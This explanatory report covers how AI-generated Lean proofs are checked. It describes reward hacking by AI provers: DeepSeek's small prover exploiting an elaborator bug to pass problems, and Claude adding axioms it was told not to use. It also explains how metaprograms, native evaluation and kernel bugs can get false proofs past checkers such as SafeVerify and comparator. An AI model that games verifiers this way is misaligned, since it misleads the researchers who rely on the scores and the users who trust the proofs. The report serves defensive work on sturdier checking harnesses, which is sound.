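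The listing doesn't rerun the kernel either. The tool lean4checker does this by reading the compiled file and sending every stored declaration through the kernel again. According to the manual, this catches bugs in how Lean tracks the environment, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. But lean4checker doesn't reject a proof for using an extra axiom, so a harness needs both checks.

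### DeepSeek's proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues reported that the large model, with 671 billion parameters, had solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark based on an American undergraduate competition. They also reported, as an "unexpected finding", that a version with 7 billion parameters had solved 13 problems that the large one hadn't. The small model frequently used library functions about cardinals, the sizes of possibly infinite sets, and they presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. They included two of its proofs in an appendix.

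Within a day, forum member Wang Jingting noticed that both of these proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Other members found a third such proof among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, as writing that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" with a hidden placeholder.

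Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the problem to the way Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, handled errors. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. The faulty proofs combined `apply?` with a step whose universe level Lean couldn't determine. Lean then processed them as follows:

1. `apply?` failed to close the goal and inserted a "synthetic" placeholder. Lean uses this kind to carry on after an error, on the assumption that it has already printed a message.
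2. Lean found the universe problem and prepared an error message.
3. The message contained the synthetic placeholder, so Lean took it for a consequence of an earlier error and didn't print it.
4. The error still stopped the elaborator before it could add the theorem to the environment or print the usual warning about placeholders.

The result was a file with no error, no warning about a placeholder and no theorem. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Lean has printed the expected messages for this example since version 4.13.0. Zhu then found a related case in newer versions, and the developers fixed it in 4.20.0. This is probably why Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the bug affects all versions before 4.20.0.

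Several common checks missed the problem. The file built successfully, and lean4checker reported nothing because there was no theorem to recheck. Auguste Poiroux reran all of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no issues, since his script also relied on Lean's messages.

Rute (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the axiom listing would have exposed the bug with an error that the theorem didn't exist. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' Lean homework also caught it, with the message "Declaration not found in submission". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator, the strict tool in Lean's manual, doesn't address this bug. That seems doubtful, because comparator has to match the proved theorem against a trusted statement, and here it would have no theorem to match.

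Poiroux found that Lean 4.9.0 had never produced the warning and that the REPL returned every message. This ruled out two earlier suggestions from forum members, that the REPL had lost the warning and that the hundreds of suggestions from `apply?` had crowded it out.

While debugging, Zhu found an unrelated bug in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the axiom listing show no axioms for an unfinished theorem. Rute briefly suggested that DeepSeek's model had exploited this bug, but DeepSeek used version 4.9.0, and another member's test showed that even 4.18.0 listed `sorryAx` correctly. Both bugs appeared in one proof because the same kind of universe problem triggers them. Lean still prints an error in the 4.19.0 case, so Zhu recommended requiring both a build without errors and a clean axiom listing.

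It is less clear how the prover came to use the trick. Zhu first thought the combination of `apply?` and a universe problem was a coincidence, but later withdrew that claim. The small model had brought in cardinals "completely out of the blue", and the cardinal function it used creates the kind of universe problem that hides the error. This and DeepSeek's remark that the small model used these functions frequently are fairly good evidence that training had reinforced the trick.

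Rute was surprised that the prover hadn't used the `apply?` loophole more, since it can close any goal. Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published contained `apply?`. Another member, Leni Aniva, guessed that training had stopped before the habit could take over. Nobody in the thread produced the training records needed to decide between the possible explanations.

The main results changed little when checked. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 of the large model's proofs with SafeVerify, GasStationManager's tool for comparing a submission with a reference statement, and all of them passed. He then found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, and after he corrected them the score was 47 out of 657. Misformalization had therefore inflated the large model's PutnamBench score by two problems,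 and the `apply?` bug hadn't inflated it. GasStationManager also ran SafeVerify on the miniF2F solutions and found only one invalid proof, the one with `apply?`.

DeepSeek later revised its paper. According to forum posts from August 2025, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and says this behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also cites DeepSeek for the small model's exploit, but it calls the flaw a compiler vulnerability, whereas Zhu's analysis places it in the elaborator.

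GasStationManager raised the possibility that DeepSeek's 671B model had written the faulty miniF2F proof. DeepSeek had removed the proof from its published solutions and lowered one entry in its table of the model's results from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18, which suggests that the model did write it.

Another possible explanation is that a 7B prover wrote the faulty step. According to the first version of the paper, DeepSeek collected that entry's results during an earlier stage of training, in which this small prover filled in the steps of longer proofs. If the small prover did write the step, the false proof may also have become training data, because DeepSeek added accepted proofs to the training set during that stage.

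The bug also affected later comparisons between provers. *Prover Agent* (2025) took DeepSeek's scores from the revised paper and reran another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, to get a reliable baseline. In Rute's thread, GasStationManager urged laboratories to put the safest available check into the training loop. The check would slow training, but a laboratory that finds an exploit only after training has already wasted much of the computing time.

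### Why native evaluation is harder to trust

Lean can settle some statements by calculation alone. One miniF2F problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, and the answer is 11. DeepSeek's proof made Lean calculate this from the definitions without compiled code. The check took several minutes and about 17.8 GB of memory, so one forum member couldn't finish it on a laptop with 16 GB. Native evaluation, which runs compiled code, is attractive because it is usually much faster.

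The compiled code, which may include hand-written replacements for library functions, can disagree with the logical definition. If they disagree on even one input, so that the kernel shows the result is A and native evaluation shows it is B, a prover can combine the two results into a contradiction and prove any theorem.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a September 2026 post by a security company, describes such a disagreement in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas the formalization Anthropic had announced runs to 13 million lines. The blue double check mark appeared beside the short proof.

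Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

The kernel worked correctly. It accepted the proof because native evaluation had added an axiom, which appeared in the axiom listing. A harness that permitted only the three usual axioms would have rejected the proof even before anyone knew about the fault.

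Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that earlier bugs in the compiler and in hand-written replacements had also led to proofs of `False`. Lean's manual describes specific uses of native evaluation inside an honest tactic as generally trustworthy, because they rely on a fixed body of code that people have vetted. General use is riskier because the author of the proof chooses what to evaluate. If the harness permits `native_decide`, a prover in training can make this choice too. It can try any function in the library, and needs only one whose compiled code disagrees with its logical definition.

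Banning native evaluation also excludes correct proofs. Oleg Murk, another forum member, found that SafeVerify rejected a proof by `native_decide` that 2 + 2 = 4. Tools such as SafeVerify and lean4checker recheck proofs with the kernel, which can't repeat a calculation done by compiled code. For small calculations, Lean's `decide +kernel` is a good substitute, because the kernel does the calculation itself and adds no axiom. For large ones, the prover has to find a proof that needs less calculation.

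### An audit of 635 published proofs

ProofGate, an audit by Yang and colleagues, provides some evidence of how common such failures are, which the DeepSeek and Gittis cases don't. They inspected the axioms behind 438 published miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover's 72-billion-parameter model. None of the 635 contained a placeholder, and none used an extra axiom apart from those for native evaluation. When only the usual three axioms were allowed, all of DeepSeek's proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina's failed because they used `native_decide`.

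DeepSeek's perfect result partly reflects the removal of the faulty proof. DeepSeek had published 439 solutions, so the 438 in the audit are almost certainly the ones that remained. Developers also select the solutions they publish and sometimes recheck them first. A collection with no invalid proofs is therefore good evidence about the published score, but little evidence of how many invalid attempts were rewarded during training.

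Each of the eleven Kimina proofs proves its theorem if the compiled code gave the right answer, and the audit found no case where it gave a wrong one. Excluding these proofs lowers Kimina's score from 80.7% (197 of the 244 test problems) to 76.2%. That drop of 4.5 percentage points is larger than many gaps between competing provers, so a comparison is fair only if the same rule on native evaluation applies to every prover.

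Yang and colleagues couldn't audit Goedel-Prover-V2 in the same way because the files its developers had released as miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

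## Checking a proof whose author may be cheating

A Lean file can contain code that changes how Lean processes the rest of the file, including the commands that report errors and axioms. How much checking a proof needs therefore depends on who wrote it. Lean's reference manual calls a proof attempt "honest" if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes and rely on buggy tactics, but it contains no code meant only to get around the system, such as the option that switches off the kernel. "Malicious" code is written to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this second class.

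Rute (2025) noted in *A better Lean checker* that a model can write malicious code in this sense without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces any exploit the model happens to find. In another thread, *FRO's new verifier* (2025), Rute imagined a prover that learns to disable the kernel after its proof passes the tactics but fails the kernel. If this happened only rarely, the developers might never notice.

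### How a file can change what Lean checks

Lean users can write their own notation, tactics and commands. Lean runs these programs, called metaprograms, while it processes a file, and they can read and write files on the computer. A file can even replace the `theorem` command with a different one, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a blog post about a bet on Lean's security. Some uses of this flexibility are honest. For example, Verso, the system for writing Lean's documentation, replaces the parser so that it can read its own format. But Niels Voss warned in Rute's first thread that a metaprogram could also alter the Lean installation itself so that it always accepts certain proofs.

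Rute's simplest example, which needs no metaprogram, redefines the plus sign between natural numbers to mean multiplication and then states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel receives the true statement 1 × 0 = 0 and correctly accepts the proof. The file builds without errors, the axiom listing shows nothing suspicious, and Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. A checker can catch the substitution automatically only by comparing the theorem with a copy of the statement that Lean compiled without the redefinition.

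Comparing the source text isn't enough, because Rute's trick leaves the text of the theorem unchanged. The checker for *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra benchmarks, confirms that every statement from the original problem appears word for word and in the right order, then runs the file through a REPL. Provers may add their own definitions and lemmas, so the trick would pass unless another rule forbids redefining notation.

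### From editor marks to lean4checker

The manual describes four checks in order of increasing strictness. All of them depend on the formal statement having the intended meaning.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of imported files are honest, checked their own theorems and used no false axioms |
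| Axiom listing | Catches placeholders and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on | The authors of imported files are honest |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that entered the environment without a kernel check | The compiled files are well formed, and nobody has changed the statement's meaning or tampered with the computer |
| comparator | Catches changed statements and protects the computer during the build | The trusted statement, the sandbox, the kernel and comparator itself |

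The check marks and the axiom listing come from the same running copy of Lean that processes the submission, so a metaprogram in the submission can interfere with both. The tool lean4checker reruns the kernel separately on the compiled files Lean saves after a build. With the `--fresh` option, it also rechecks everything the file imports, including Mathlib.

Rute's example passes lean4checker because the tool has no reference statement to compare it with. The tool also loads compiled files without validating their format, so an attacker can craft a file that interferes with the check.

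GasStationManager's tool SafeVerify adds the missing comparison between a compiled submission and a compiled reference file. It reruns the submission through the kernel and checks that each reference theorem is present with the same type and uses only the three standard axioms. In Rute's example, the types differ because they refer to different operations. SafeVerify's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists three sites that use the tool to check proofs, including a marketplace for theorems.

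Mario Carneiro found that SafeVerify, which GasStationManager designed for single-file submissions, doesn't recheck the files that a submission imports. Someone submitting a proof in several files could therefore hide a bad declaration in one of the imported files. In January 2026, Hanson (2026) reported in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* that a crafted file had passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify but not comparator. GasStationManager patched SafeVerify within six hours.

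### How comparator checks a submission

Henrik Böving wrote comparator at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. In the thread about the new verifier, he explained its basic assumption: the user trusts one file, the challenge, and treats the other, the solution, as "arbitrarily evil". The challenge states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A configuration file lists the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the check then runs as follows:

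1. Comparator builds the challenge and exports its declarations and proofs to a text format.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. These steps run in a sandbox that restricts where programs can write.
3. Outside the sandbox, it compares each listed theorem's statement in the two exports, along with every definition the statement depends on.
4. It checks that the solution's proofs use only permitted axioms.
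5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned on the option, through nanoda as well.

Rute's example fails at step 3, because the challenge uses ordinary addition. A theorem that Lean has silently dropped, as in DeepSeek's faulty proofs, can't pass either, because it isn't in the export. Böving confirmed this in the thread. Step 5 catches any false theorem that a metaprogram has added without a kernel check.

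The text export protects comparator itself. A compiled Lean file contains memory pointers, and a program that loads the file follows them without checking where they lead. An attacker who controls these pointers may be able to take over the program and make it print "accept". Comparator therefore never loads the solution's compiled file. The exporter loads it inside the sandbox instead. An attacker who takes over the exporter can send comparator only text, which still has to pass the remaining steps.

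Comparator can also reject valid proofs, because the two statements have to match exactly and an equivalent statement in a different form fails. In Patel's forum thread *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem* (2025), Eric Wieser pointed out that even identical source text can produce different expressions in two files, because Lean may give different names to the helper declarations it creates. In training, a false rejection withholds a reward the prover earned but doesn't train it to cheat.

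### What the user still has to get right

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user controls the challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings. It doesn't hold if the user has already compiled the solution, because a metaprogram in the solution could have altered the challenge, or if they run comparator from an account with administrator rights. The sandboxing program has a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix, and the recommended command includes a workaround.

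The kernel has to be correct too. With nanoda turned on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sample configuration leaves nanoda off. That matters because *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a kernel bug that could be exploited even through comparator.

The challenge is often the weakest part of this setup. Rute suggested generating challenge files automatically from long AI-written proofs, so that a person would have to read only the statements and definitions. Böving called this "an easy trap", because the challenge would then come from the untrusted author. Rute replied that many proofs never had a challenge. He suggested instead restating the theorem independently and using the existing proof to prove the new version.

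*Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) shows how easily this independence is lost. The mathematicians gave AxiomProver, an AI system, three theorems in ordinary mathematical language, and it wrote both the Lean statements and the proofs. Comparator could show that the proofs match the Lean statements, but someone would still have to compare those statements with the original theorems.

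Comparator now also accepts challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. The solver can often game such a challenge by submitting a restatement of the problem as the answer, for example when a contest problem asks for a value. Comparator's documentation therefore requires that every definition the solver fills in be checked further, possibly by a person.

### What strict checking costs during training

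The manual recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Reinforcement learning resembles such a competition because every accepted attempt earns a reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues accordingly recommend the strictest possible checking in training rewards. But Böving said comparator wasn't built for training. He reported that it took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about an Erdős problem, and guessed that training would need each check to take about a second or less.

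Checking a million attempts at 20 seconds each would take about 5,600 core-hours. Rute pointed out that only attempts that build need the full check. If 5% build, the total falls to about 280 core-hours, which seems manageable for a large laboratory. The delay may be a bigger problem than the total. Jannis Limperg, another forum member, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while the checker works through each batch. A training program could avoid some of this idle time by generating new attempts during the check, though the prover would then learn from its results a little later.

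Böving also said that the 20-second check covered all of Mathlib. That seems unlikely, because Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists 36.8 minutes for kiota, an independent kernel, to check the whole library. The check probably covered only the parts the proof used. Either way, rechecking the same trusted library for every attempt is wasteful. A faster version could treat Mathlib's theorems as permitted axioms and skip their proofs.

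Böving didn't want an official fast mode, because people would no longer know what "it passed the official checker" meant. Limperg thought clear documentation would solve this, and Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. Rute worried that without a fast and reasonably safe tool, labs would train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's everyday interface.

Existing fast checkers save time by trusting more of Lean. Kimina Lean Server keeps many copies of Lean running to check attempts in parallel. It returns compilation results and reports any use of `sorry`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* uses the server as the reward throughout its experiments. A reward based only on those results would accept Rute's example, because nothing compares the theorem with a separately compiled statement.

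*AXLE* (2026) describes a stricter fast check, Axiom's `verify_proof`. It compares the submission with a formal statement and permits only the three standard axioms, but it assumes that every theorem in the environment has already passed through the kernel. *AXLE* calls this "rarely an issue" for typical AI-generated proofs, but Axiom Math warns in its documentation that a creative adversary can get invalid proofs accepted, and it refers users with untrusted code to slower tools. Users can also permit native evaluation by allowing any axiom whose name fits a certain pattern, but an adversary can give a false axiom a matching name.

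Rute proposed combining fast and slow checks. A harness would screen attempts with a fast check, assign rewards using a checker with a trusted copy of Mathlib, and recheck everything from scratch every night or week. If a slow check rejected something that a faster one had accepted, the developers would have found either a bug or an exploit. A prover could still collect rewards for an exploit until the next full check.

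### Which checks projects use

Some benchmarks use fairly simple checks. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 proof targets in applied mathematics, accepts an attempt if the file compiles and passes additional integrity checks. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, has its own checker for user-submitted proofs, which builds the theorem from a stored statement, permits the three standard axioms and runs each check in a new container without network access. But the checker uses Lean 4.19.0, the version in which Zhu found that the axiom listing could miss an unfinished proof. It is safe from that bug only if it also rejects files with errors.

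Several recent evaluations use comparator. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the model works in one container and comparator runs in another with a clean copy of Lean. Neither container has network access. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives each agent a disposable copy of the project. The agent can read the trusted statements, but only its submission files count, so editing the statements does not help it.

The choice between SafeVerify and comparator mattered little for the proofs in OEIS Open. OEIS Open scored its submissions with SafeVerify, as AlphaProof Nexus had, and Adamczewski later ran comparator on the same proofs. Comparator confirmed every proof SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory.

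The difference between compiling and passing SafeVerify was larger in tests by Patel, who had coding agents attempt problems from several benchmarks in late 2025. The agents produced 371 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, and SafeVerify accepted 332 of them. The other 39 were invalid or disallowed, and most of them used native evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to. The axiom listing can easily catch both problems. Comparator mainly adds protection against rarer attacks, although a prover trained against a weak checker might use them more often than these general-purpose agents did.

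### Can a proof assistant withstand an adversary?

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 blog post co-written by the formal-methods researcher Max von Hippel, argues that proof assistants are "not adversarially robust". It warns that an AI may use an axiom that doesn't suit the user's purpose. For instance, the AI can use the axiom of choice to prove that an algorithm exists without providing one that runs. The post also argues that proof assistants have back doors. ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and the post uses this feature to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Finally, it cites soundness bugs in proof assistants such as Agda, whose developers had 9 open and 74 closed reports about proofs of false statements.

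A harness can deal with the first two problems by leaving the axiom of choice off its list of permitted axioms when the user needs a working algorithm, and by rejecting ACL2 files that mark code as trusted. Soundness bugs are harder to deal with because they are in the checker itself. Von Hippel and his co-authors said they knew of no case in which such a bug had made an AI's false claim more convincing, but they expected this to become more likely.

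One commenter agreed that Lean wasn't robust but thought proof assistants were "much closer than other systems". The commenter argued that repairing them was a promising way to get a reward that could withstand reinforcement learning, if anyone needed one. The commenter attributed Lean's weaknesses to a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and knew of no holes in its kernel. One of the post's authors replied, "I agree with everything you said here." They disagreed more about how much Lean's weaknesses should worry people who train models against it than about Lean's current state.

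Later developments support both sides. A comment in a later copy of the discussion notes that Lean now has comparator, a checker intended to withstand adversaries. Comparator was already available when the post appeared, but in December Rute (2025) had described such tools as "at best, in beta". It blocks changed statements, forbidden axioms and unchecked theorems, so the commenter was right that much of the problem could be repaired. But the kernel bug that could get past comparator shows that the kernel was less safe than the commenter had believed.

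Von Hippel has since bet $256 against his co-author on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The co-author writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that companies have strong financial reasons to train on Lean. He also thinks OpenAI may have found some of the soundness bugs it reported because its models were already exploiting them.

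His co-author also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch the exploits quickly. Metaprogramming also helps defenders, who can use it to inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. In a recent fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the kernel accepted a malformed definition, but Lean reported an error when someone wrote the same definition as ordinary source code. Comparator's text export also lets experts study a proof without running the author's programs. The co-author worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since models can produce 100 million lines of code.

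The result of the bet will be weak evidence about whether comparator is safe as a training reward. Von Hippel could win with a subtly wrong statement even if comparator and the kernel worked perfectly. If he loses because experts spot every fake within 48 hours, a training run would still lack that protection, because the prover is rewarded within seconds and nobody reads most of the proofs.

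## Bugs in the kernel and checking with several kernels

Every check of a Lean proof ends with a kernel, and a soundness bug in the kernel lets someone prove a false statement. One such proof is enough to prove everything else. In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no way to construct a proof. A proof by cases has to deal with each way its hypothesis could have arisen, and for `False` there are no cases to deal with, so any conclusion follows at once:

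```lean
theorem anything (impossible : False) (P : Prop) : P :=
  impossible.elim
```

A proof of `False` can be used to prove any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. A prover that finds one can paste it into every attempt and collect every reward. Comparing the statement with a trusted copy doesn't help, because the two match. Listing the axioms exposed Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it doesn't help if the bug is in the kernel.

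### Searching for proofs of False with AI

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and some in independent Lean kernels, but none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin's search found nothing in Lean, but between 22 July and 21 August Lean's developers released fixes for eight problems that they classed as soundness bugs. Six were in the official kernel, one in the module system and one in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. At least one was probably in the version Stérin searched, since the much older version 4.28.0 also has it. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a stronger model or a longer search would also find nothing.

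The first fix, released on 22 July, was for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel requires definitions to contain no free variables, which are names that nothing in the definition introduces, but it didn't enforce this for opaque definitions, which later proofs can't expand. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to prove any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1, such a program already had "other, blunter" ways to get a bad proof accepted (Lean, 2026). The bug didn't affect Comparator, because Comparator runs the kernel in a separate process.

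### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that repeatedly changes a positive whole number, halving it if it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it for nearly a century.

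On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry` and needed no extra axiom. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix ready within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. These details are from de Moura's postmortem, as quoted at length by skybrian, a user of the discussion site Tildes, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

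Kumar is a formal-methods specialist and a co-author of Candle, a proof assistant with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. He published the disproof openly. The case shows that an expert working with a model could get a false theorem past the kernel, but it is not evidence that any model has cheated this way during training.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. Here is a harmless example:

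```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees below it. The definition is "nested" because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a special-purpose list of trees, and checks that type instead.

Some types also take a parameter that their contents never mention, such as a label attached to a list. Lean's developers call this a phantom parameter. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, and nothing else checked the expressions the user had supplied for them. An expression that broke Lean's typing rules could therefore go undetected, and Kumar's proof used one to derive `False`.

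Ordinary source code can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks these arguments before the kernel receives them. An attacker has to write a metaprogram that passes the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura's postmortem calls the error an implementation bug, because Lean's written rules forbid the expression and the kernel skipped a check.

The Lean Language Reference confirms that comparator did not protect against this bug. Kumar's bad expression was part of a definition, so the text export included it, and the official kernel, which comparator runs in a separate process, skipped the same check.

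The disproof also passed nanoda, the Rust kernel by Chris Bailey that comparator can run as a second check, if the copy was about a week old. Nanoda did check the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but it had a bug in how it checked projections, which are expressions that take one part out of a structured object, such as the first half of a pair. Each projection names the type of object it applies to, and the old nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof had a malformed projection in the spot that the official kernel never checked, and the old nanoda accepted it.

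Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation for the timing, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. Users who had turned on nanoda for extra safety were protected only if they had updated it within the previous few days.

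The independent kernel lean4lean had the same bug as the official one because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. By 25 August, both lean4lean and the current nanoda rejected a test file made from the exploit, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

### More bugs in August

Lean's developers made further repairs to the kernel after the Collatz case. The notes on version 4.33.0, released on 10 August (Lean, 2026), list twelve changes that fix soundness bugs or make Lean more robust. They include the earlier fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug, and some of the others are only precautions. Two of the changes fixed bugs that affected comparator users, namely the Collatz bug and a failure to recognize certain expressions that could turn out to stand for `Prop`, Lean's type of all propositions. Users who also ran an up-to-date nanoda were safe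 from both.

Eleven days later, version 4.33.1 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them using the company's internal models. According to the notes on version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), the bugs came from "AI adversarial testing" and are triggered only by deliberately constructed input, not by ordinary source code.

One of the three bugs involved reading data out of a proof, which Lean must not allow because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, either 0 or 1 can be used to prove that some number is smaller than 2. If a program could recover the number from the proof, 0 would equal 1, because the two proofs are equal. The kernel is supposed to prevent this by checking whether an object is a proof before it permits a projection. When it couldn't tell, it treated the object as ordinary data instead of rejecting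 the expression.

Another bug involved a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition never gives a wrong "yes", but it sometimes misses an equality. It may match A with B and B with C but fail to match A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already matched, and it would then answer "yes" for A and C too. That answer is correct, but it meant that the result of a comparison could change depending on which comparisons the kernel had made before. A crafted input used this change to make the kernel generate a definition whose parts disagreed, and derived `False` from the disagreement. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits based on this bug.

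The last bug was in Lean's runtime. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object so that it can free the object when nothing refers to it. If the count overflowed, Lean could free an object that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`.

Version 4.33.1 also raised the minimum version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Bugs in older versions of GMP can cause Lean to accept incorrect results in rare cases, and the official Linux downloads had included one of those versions (Lean, 2026). GMP is part of Lean's trusted base even though it was written outside the Lean project.

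### What a second kernel is worth

Suppose that two kernels each accept 1% of false proofs. If their errors are independent, both kernels accept 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of false proofs. But the errors of two kernels are rarely independent. If the second kernel accepts 10% of the false proofs that the first accepts, both accept 0.1% of all false proofs. If it accepts 50% of them, both accept 0.5%.

The bugs from July and August 2026 give a rough idea of s. Five of them mattered to people who check untrusted proofs in a separate process:

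| Bug in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check in nested types (Collatz) | Not affected, but an old version had a different bug that the same proof exploited | Affected |
| Unrecognized `Prop` | Not affected | Not reported |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Not affected | Not reported |
| Data taken out of proofs | Affected | Believed not affected |
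| Overflowing reference count | Not affected | Possibly affected, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

The current nanoda shared one of the five bugs. If s were 20%, the combined risk would be 0.2%, twenty times the figure for independent kernels. Five bugs are far too few for an estimate, especially since people found them by searching for weaknesses. Still, if s were 1%, the chance of seeing any shared bug among five would be only about 5%.

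The table also shows two ways kernels can share a fault. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author ported the official code. nanoda is a separate program in a different language, but it still contained the same mistake about data and proofs, perhaps because its author followed the same design.

The 1% in this calculation is the risk from a proof that nobody designed to fool the kernels. An attacker can look for a bug in each kernel separately. If an expert with a good model needs a month per kernel to find a bug, fooling two kernels takes two months, plus the time needed to fit both bugs into a single proof. The attacker's work therefore only adds up across kernels, even though the defender's probabilities multiply. Ten kernels would still be a much better defence than two, if somebody keeps all ten up to date.

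If the harness rewards only proofs that every kernel accepts, training gives the prover no credit for finding part of an exploit. With two kernels, a proof that exploits a bug in one kernel but is rejected by the other earns 0, the same as nonsense. If a prover would find each half of the exploit once in a million attempts, and the two are independent, it would find both together once in a trillion attempts. This protection disappears if the prover is an agent that can run the kernels itself, because it can then perfect one half before starting on the other.

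The harness can also reject attempts that contain metaprograms, since ordinary source code can't trigger the Collatz bug or the three bugs that Selsam reported. This is a small restriction for provers that write only standard tactics, but a bigger one for agents that build their own. The harness would also need a reliable way to recognize metaprograms in a language that lets users redefine its syntax.

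### Testing kernels against each other

Lean's developers host a public comparison of kernels, the Lean Kernel Arena. It runs each kernel on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. A kernel may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and this doesn't count as an error.

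The round in progress in late November 2026 had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The Arena calculates the times below from the number of instructions executed, so they don't depend on the computer.

| Kernel | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, version 4.35.0 | 0 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 33.7 minutes |
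| nanoda | 0 of 97 | 148 (declined 2) | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 0 of 97 | 143 (rejected 7) | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | 0 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 63 seconds |

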